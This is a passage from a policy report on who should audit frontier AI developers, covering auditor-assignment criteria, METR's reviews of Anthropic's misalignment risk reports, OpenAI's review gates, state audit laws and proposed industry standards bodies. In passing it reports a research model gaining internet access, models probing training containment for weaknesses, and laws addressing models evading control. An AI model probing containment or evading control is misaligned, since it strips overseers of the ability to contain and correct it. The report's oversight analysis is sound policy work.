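| Risk uncertainty | How poorly people understand the risks | Length of international standards, and the share still in development |
| Potential for externalities | How badly third parties could be hurt | Ratings in a national risk register |
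| Public salience | How important the public thinks the risks are | Google News results over five years |
| Market size and concentration | How the industry's revenue is spread among companies | The Herfindahl index, which is higher when a few companies dominate |
| Verification costs | How hard it is to check a company's claims | How invasive the audit is |
| Information sensitivity | How much harm a leak from the audit could do | Government secrecy classifications |
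| Skill specificity | How rare the necessary expertise is | Market salaries |

They also described four kinds of auditor. Public bodies are the most independent but slow to expand. Auditors appointed by a public body bring specialist knowledge and have a reason to do good work if they want another appointment. Auditors selected by the company can expand quickly but have a reason to be lenient. A company's internal auditors see everything but are the least independent.

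Across the nine cases, public bodies did more of the auditing where the market was concentrated and where risk uncertainty, potential for externalities, verification costs and information sensitivity were high. Stein and colleagues call the last four factors together "criticality". They rated nuclear cybersecurity's possible harm as catastrophic, its information as highly sensitive and its market as concentrated. Public bodies judge these audits and share the work of collecting evidence with the plants' own staff. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices, because the devices are too numerous and varied for a public body to test each one, and a faulty device does relatively little harm and is fairly easy to check.

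From this pattern they derived a three-step logic for assigning an audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. A company may choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardized.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favors private auditors, provided that they do not need sensitive information.
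3. Choose the kind of auditor whose independence and capacity match those answers.

One example is a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, in which the evaluator examines the model's internals. Under step 1, this test would go to a public body because the possible harm is severe, the methods are unsettled and the results could themselves be dangerous. Step 2 doesn't change that, because only a few companies train frontier models and the number of tests should be manageable. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the company.

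The same reasoning supports giving other work to private auditors under public supervision. They could check whether a company's emergency procedures exist and function, since auditors in other industries have long done similar work. They could also run standardized benchmarks, which require only the ability to query the model. Most security audits also belong with private auditors, although some would expose information as sensitive as anything in a weapons test.

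A public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of auditing staff to do its share, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. Stein and colleagues don't expect this division of work to be permanent. In aviation and health care, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standardized guidelines and eventually let private auditors take over some of the work.

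Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works, which is a serious limitation. They assumed that a regime is effective when the auditor suits the conditions of the industry, and then described how governments had matched auditors to those conditions. If governments matched them badly, applying the three-step logic would repeat the mistake. The risk monitoring of financial securities is a reason for caution, because rating agencies gave high grades to mortgage products that collapsed in 2008.

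The measurements are also crude. News results reflect editors' preferences as well as public fears, and nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven factors. Stein and colleagues call their staffing figure a rough first estimate, and they scaled it to the American generative AI industry of 2024, worth $25 billion. Their recommendation about the most sensitive tests seems stronger than the others because it doesn't depend much on the statistics. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs a security clearance and should have no incentive to please the company.

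### Review gates inside OpenAI

In late 2026 companies still ran many of the most sensitive tests themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, as Astra did, must also have them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

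OpenAI was already revising the framework before it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported the revision in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and also reported that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. That is a large expense to accept voluntarily, and a competitor that skipped the monitoring would save the money.

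In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

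Internal reviewers see problems early and their company can act on them at once, advantages that outsiders mostly lack. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, a pause that no outside evaluator could have ordered. But the leaders who can reject the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and outsiders can't easily tell how often they have rejected it or why.

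### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports and has asked METR to review several of them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, through a chain of eight claims. These include claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

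On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

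That is less reassuring than the headline suggests. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do great harm, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and the methods may not show when it no longer holds.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR judged that someone who read only Anthropic's public version would have come away with too favorable an impression. That reader could not have discovered this from the evidence provided.

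The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before publication. METR had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. An evaluator that habitually flattered Anthropic would probably not have written either review, but the right of veto still matters because outsiders might not know about a review that a company had suppressed.

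### Employee-like access

Amodei's pledge in September 2026 was meant to give evaluators access to much more than documents. He proposed that every frontier company let an embedded team check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. The companies that signed the White House accord that month also promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI began its own program in November.

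Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced access for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the information and share their reasoned conclusions. It wanted evaluators who were experts in how tests can go wrong and who held no shares in the company. A Japanese article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that six METR staff had received company hardware, desks and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

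The results of this deeper access came out on November 5 and concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous risk report.

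METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether the redactions had affected them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about them.

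Deeper access therefore made METR better informed but left the public more dependent on METR's judgment. Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review in October, when the evaluators had seen relatively little, but removed most of the best evidence in November, when they saw far more. Protecting commercial secrets is legitimate, but a second expert might well read ambiguous evidence differently. One remedy would be to let a government institute, or another evaluator with no commercial interest, see the unredacted version.

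Some critics doubt that METR can be an effective check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the new access began, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had dated or lived with the people they were auditing.

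METR's published disagreements are evidence that these ties haven't made it timid. But Anthropic can still decide for itself what to do when it reads that a threshold may have been crossed. The field is small, so banning every friendship between evaluators and developers might leave few evaluators who understand the models. METR has at least examined more than one company, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents working inside the companies that develop them.

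### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what those employees may safely share. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, denying that they had mishandled anything.

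OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

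Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

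Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher could break a genuine confidentiality rule while trying to do useful safety work. Whatever happened, an OpenAI employee who has read about it now has a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. A company could reduce that hesitation by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and by having someone other than the employee's managers make the final decision on alleged breaches.

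### AISI and CAISSI

Government institutes could avoid some of these problems because they don't compete with the companies and their staff can hold security clearances. But the British and American institutes are in very different condition from each other.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, AISI. That would give AISI about $80 million. Stein and colleagues found a salary of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst. At that salary, CAISSI's whole budget would pay about 80 people and leave nothing for computers, while AISI's would pay about 650. Only AISI's budget is anywhere near large enough for the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues thought necessary, and their estimate was for the larger American industry.

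CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of the center's parent institute was also serving as acting director. Other staff have left as well, and experienced testers are hard to replace. A company negotiating over access will also know if the official it is dealing with may soon leave.

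The two institutes differ just as much in what they publish. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident on August 4, although the report was awkward for the institute and for a company whose voluntary cooperation it needs. In October it published another report alongside Anthropic's. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) notes that the institute also issued technical guidance that month on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the center exists to test, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

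The strongest doubts about CAISSI concern its independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

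Others see an advantage in the arrangement. A small center deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and closer contact with the president's staff could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The argument is reasonable, because an independent warning has no effect if nobody with power reads it. AISI is also part of a government, so its staff are not independent of ministers either.

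The available evidence doesn't show that the White House has changed any finding, or that the new reporting line caused the center's silence. Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, months before news of the arrangement came out. But without those reports, worries about political interference are hard to dispel. CAISI officials could brief the White House first and still publish the center's methods and results on a fixed schedule, with secret details removed. Outsiders could then compare them with the work of AISI and METR and would have some chance of noticing interference.

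## Private auditors and industry standards bodies under public supervision

A government that cannot hire hundreds of testers can leave much of the testing to private organizations and supervise them. In the full arrangement, the government first decides what result it wants, for example that a model's safeguards should block nearly all requests for help breaking into a hospital's network. It then licenses organizations it considers able to check this. A company hires one of these verifiers, or the government assigns it one, and the verifier tests the model. The government checks the verifier's work by repeating some of its tests or going through its records, and withdraws the license if the work is careless or dishonest.

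California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that include some of these parts and omit others. The omissions matter because an audit can look much the same from outside whether or not anyone checks the auditor.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Elected governments would set the goals. The private regulators would devise ways of meeting them and compete for clients.

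Hadfield and Clark wanted to avoid two problems. Legislatures and agencies often lack the specialized knowledge to turn the public's demands into technical rules, and companies that regulate themselves have that knowledge but don't answer to voters. A private regulator could pay enough to hire technical experts. It would also have a commercial reason to invent better tests, since a cheaper test that still met the government's goals would attract clients.

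Private regulators might compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark relied on the government to prevent this by monitoring results and revoking licenses. That should work where harm is frequent enough to measure. For example, if a government licensed five private regulators for self-driving cars, it could compare their clients' crash rates after a year or two. AI catastrophes would be too rare for this kind of comparison, much as reactor disasters were too rare for Weinberg's engineers to measure their rate. For rare harms, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires experts of its own, though fewer than if it ran every test itself.

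Fathom, an American think tank, promoted a related plan in which governments would authorize independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's Shana Mansbach said at a February 2026 panel, recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), that regulators would choose outcomes such as child safety, data privacy and controllability, and the IVOs would keep the tests up to date. She expected companies to want verification because it would clarify their legal liability, help them get insurance and reassure customers, much as a UL safety mark does on electrical goods.

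Hiroki Hibuka of Kyoto University, on the same panel, thought executives were unlikely to pay for audits without a clear economic benefit. He suggested governments could create one by requiring verified AI in their own contracts. His doubt matters most for voluntary schemes like the one California adopted.

### California's voluntary verifiers and registered auditors

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill offered participating companies an "immunity shield" against claims for personal injury and property damage caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. The committee noted that Fathom hoped to become one of those bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue businesses, both opposed the bill.

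SB 813 no longer contained the liability shield when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant to a lawsuit over harm, but not as conclusive, so a company that has paid for verification can still lose. Dropping the shield was probably a good change, since nobody yet knows how reliable the verifiers will be, but it also removed the strongest incentive to hire one.

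The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs, along with procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess risk, employ people with enough technical skill and stay free of control by the companies they assess. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

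SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Hadfield and Clark wanted government to set the required outcome, but California has not said how safe a model should be. The state will judge whether a verifier is competent, and the verifiers propose their own measures. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but it does not have to include its findings about particular models.

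A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more generally. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, including audits of hiring software and frontier models. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in the state without registering. AB 1405 does not itself require any AI company to commission an audit.

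The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets rules on auditor independence. An auditor may not have an interest in the audited company, other than reasonable pay for the audit, that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. It may not audit a system that it materially helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone to the audit who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the company within the previous twelve months.

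The rule for auditors who move to companies they have audited is weaker. An earlier version barred them from accepting a job with an audited company for twelve months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. An auditor who hopes to work at a frontier company, where salaries are much higher than at most auditing firms, has a reason to keep its managers happy.

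An auditor must report to the company each deficiency and any important gap in the evidence or access the auditor received. METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions suggests this could be useful, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to send the report to the state. Members of the public, including the auditor's own employees, can report misconduct to the agency, which may then investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. The agency passes complaints about accountants in good standing to the state accountancy board. Because the law does not require the agency to repeat any auditor's work, the agency will depend heavily on complaints from people who may not have seen the evidence.

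Even this supervision costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the law. The top of that range equals the entire annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing center, though California can recover reasonable costs by charging auditors fees.

Supporters see both laws as preparation for compulsory audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that two members of Congress from opposing parties have circulated a draft bill that would license IVOs and require large frontier developers to hire them. It adds that Virginia has told officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible.

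### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. That probably means a handful of companies.

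From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious acts (such as a cyberattack) carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and how it handles risks from using models internally.

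Each company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

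The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with its duties. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds in the company's framework are strict enough, so the company still chooses how much risk to run. This law, too, leaves out Fathom's original idea that government would set the outcomes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a court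 might be able to obtain it later. But an official checking the auditor's work will normally start with a copy that the audited company has redacted.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois audit duty |
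|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Auditors that want state designation as IVOs | Anyone auditing AI controls needed to comply with California law | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Mandatory | The state sets criteria by 2028; IVOs report each year | Auditors register from 2029 and follow independence rules | An outside audit every year from 2028 |
| Voluntary | Seeking designation, and hiring an IVO | Commissioning an audit, unless another law requires it | Nothing about having the audit, but the company chooses the auditor |
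| Who pays for the audit | The assessed company may | The audited company may | The developer may |
| How the state checks auditors | It can suspend or end a designation | It can investigate complaints and remove auditors | It receives redacted reports |

### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

All three laws allow the audited company to choose and pay its auditor. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state pollution regulator. As under these laws, the factory chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a randomized trial in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different way of choosing and paying auditors.

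They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the existing system. The new rules made these changes:

- Factories no longer chose their auditors, because the experimenters assigned auditors at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. In the second year their pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.
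- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audits and repeated the readings.

The existing system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied.

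Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They had the same equipment and training for both jobs but reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules. Better training or stricter entry requirements would therefore probably have done little to reduce false reports. This is a warning for California, whose laws emphasize auditors' qualifications.

At the end of the trial, factories under the new rules also had lower emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from honest reports because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme cases.

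The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories received them all together. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a company's safety team has enough authority. Back-checking should work well for the standardized tests and procedural checks that suit private auditors, and less well where specialists still disagree about what to measure.

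The main lesson still seems likely to carry over. Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, and SB 813 bans such terms for IVOs, but a client can still pressure its auditor if it can hire a different one next year. Illinois could address this by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning one at random to each developer and paying it from a common fund. Large developers will already have to pay the state a fee from 2027, so the state could collect the money the same way. Finding enough qualified auditors to make random assignment meaningful would be harder.

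### Credit ratings and a small number of clients

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, were also private assessors with official recognition. They failed badly under the usual arrangement, in which the client chooses and pays the assessor. Investors once bought the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began recognizing certain agencies for use in its rules, and regulators came to rely on their grades when deciding what banks and funds could safely hold. An issuer therefore had a strong reason to want a high grade and could take its business to whichever agency would give one.

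The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received the top grade that year. The conflict of interest was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that honest analysts could have made. But the agencies earned fees from every deal, so they had little reason to look for such mistakes.

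Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better, although issuers paid for those too. One plausible reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency could annoy any one of them without losing much business, whereas a few investment banks brought it most of its mortgage deals.

The more clients an auditor has, the less it gains by hiding one client's failure. Suppose an auditor has N clients that each pay the same fee, and one of them has failed. If the auditor reports the failure, it loses that client and keeps N − 1 fees. If it hides the failure, it keeps all N fees unless the government repeats the audit, in which case it loses its license and every fee. If the government repeats the audit with probability q, hiding the failure brings in (1 − q) × N fees on average, which is more than N − 1 whenever q is less than 1/N.

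If an auditor has 50 clients, the government needs to repeat only 2% of its audits to make honesty more profitable than lying. If the auditor has five clients, the government has to repeat 20%, and if it has two, half. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that a repeat audit always catches a false report and that an honest auditor always loses a client it fails. But they suggest that the government needs to repeat a much larger share of audits in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, than in an industry with hundreds of companies. These figures change if the government assigns the auditors, because a client that fails an audit can no longer take its fee elsewhere.

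The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign rating agencies to some of the kinds of complex financial products that had failed. The final law required a study first, and the SEC did not adopt the system. Governments evidently find it hard to take the choice of assessor away from an industry, even after a disaster.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a body without government

Another option is for a single body to write the standards, with industry funding and government supervision. On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

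The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, which writes rules, examines firms and disciplines those that break the rules. FINRA is a private organization, but the law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to join. The SEC, a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* summarizes Hassabis's version. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, passing through it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. This requirement would give the body a power over releases that outside evaluators currently lack.

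The White House was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan. AI companies had complained that the government was intervening case by case. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed another release at the government's request. The plan would have given the AI industry and Wall Street, which was worried about cyberattacks, a larger part in setting standards.

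The proposal left open which tests the regulator would run, who would pay and how much the SEC would do. The SEC was in some ways a strange choice because, although it knows how to supervise a self-regulatory body, its expertise is in protecting investors, and it would have had to recognize a bad test for biological weapons risks.

The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

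*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had chosen the name tentatively and that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known people as chief executive but had not explained how the body would enforce anything.

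The companies still cite FINRA as their model, but unlike FINRA, their version would have no law compelling developers to join and no public agency to approve its standards or hear appeals. A company that disliked a decision could therefore presumably leave, unless pressure from customers, insurers or rival companies deterred it.

The authority could still gain legal influence indirectly. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and under AB 1405 registered auditors must use widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. If the new authority's standards became the usual ones, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have helped write the standards auditors use to judge them under state law. California's agency could prevent this by adopting further professional standards for auditors, but it would need people who know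 enough to see when the industry's standards are too weak.

### Talent, speed and the charge of a cartel

The best argument for an industry-funded body is that the government has not paid for a good public one. Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. CAISSI's budget is far too small for this. An industry body could also offer salaries that government agencies can rarely match, and it could replace a test within weeks if a new model made it useless, whereas a legislature might take a year or more to change a statute.

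Another advantage of bringing rivals together is that a common standard lets them all test more without giving any of them an edge. Without one, a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each may test less than it would like. The benefit is real even if the companies also have selfish reasons for wanting the standard.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere sees the same agreement among competitors very differently, and in September he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", who may take part and whose interests the rules protect. David Sacks's point about the fixed costs of safety rules also applies here, since the incumbents would have little reason to look for cheaper tests.

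In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that exchange members had fixed together, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. An AI standards body with no public supervisor would find it harder to argue for a similar exemption. Its founders might then fear a lawsuit and avoid the strongest commitments, such as agreeing when members may release models.

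Gomez runs a competitor, so he too has a commercial interest. But his objection would apply even if the founders acted in good faith. They could partly answer it by giving smaller companies and outsiders real votes and publishing the reasons for each standard. Bill Gates, who does not sell a frontier model, also said in September that self-regulation would not be enough, according to Stan.

### Separating standards, infrastructure and evaluation

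In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen (formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi, and Kat Duffy (who works on technology policy at the council) offer a more thorough remedy. They think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable and that whether it lasts will depend on the details. They see the credit rating system as the closest precedent for companies funding their own evaluators.

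FINRA protects its independence by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. This may not be enough, because the public governors' interests can shift over time until the board stops putting public priorities first. A similar body for AI could also face problems that brokers' regulators never did. With early access to every frontier model, it would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings could be national security secrets. Allied governments might not trust an American body funded by its own industry, and the public might not trust one that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs and privacy.

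They would separate three functions, both structurally and financially:

- Standards are the specifications that say what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for writing them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for running tests. AI companies could pay for this, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already develops common benchmarks, and every evaluator could use it.
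- Evaluation is the work of testing a particular model against the standards.

The division puts industry money where it can do the least harm. Google would gain little control over the verdict on its own model by paying for a simulated hospital network that every evaluator can use. If it paid the people who decide how many successful break-ins are acceptable, it would have a much better chance of getting a limit that suits it. Shared infrastructure would also reduce small companies' fixed costs.

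Some influence would remain, because whoever builds the simulated network decides which attacks it can represent, and every evaluator who used it could miss a weak point that the builders left out. Neutral funding may also be hard to find. Governments can be unreliable funders, as CAISSI's recent history shows, and some of the foundations most interested in AI safety have large donors with investments in AI companies. A levy fixed in advance by law, and collected and spent by a public agency, would probably be better than annual contributions from either.

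Independence also depends on guaranteed access, according to the paper. Money can't secure that access, and a private standards body can secure it only if its members agree or a law compels them. The paper also notes that tests go out of date and that certifying a model once is not enough when it keeps changing. The Illinois audit is annual, but some companies release several models a year, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures months before the company trains its most dangerous model.

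Even with neutral funding, the experts who write the standards should not make the final decision on acceptable risk. They could propose a specification, explain the drawbacks of stricter and looser versions, and leave approval to a regulator or legislature. Similarly, the SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment before deciding whether to accept them.

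## Regulators' powers to obtain evidence and stop a release

Congress gave the SEC the power to reject rules that FINRA proposes. A regulator of frontier AI would need not only power over standards but also the ability to find out whether a particular model meets them and to act on its findings before the model does harm.

Regulators obtain evidence and stop releases mainly through five powers: access to models, safety evidence before release, incident reports, legally enforced thresholds, and authority to restrict or withdraw a model. Governments hold these powers in odd combinations. California receives incident reports but cannot stop a release, and in June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market without having published any rules for doing so.

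### What each power is for

A right of access lets the regulator, or testers acting for it, use the model, including versions without safeguards, and read records of how the model behaved. The regulator can then decide whether to believe the company's own results. Without that right, a tester can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work. Politico reported in September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days but had no legal means of getting it back sooner.

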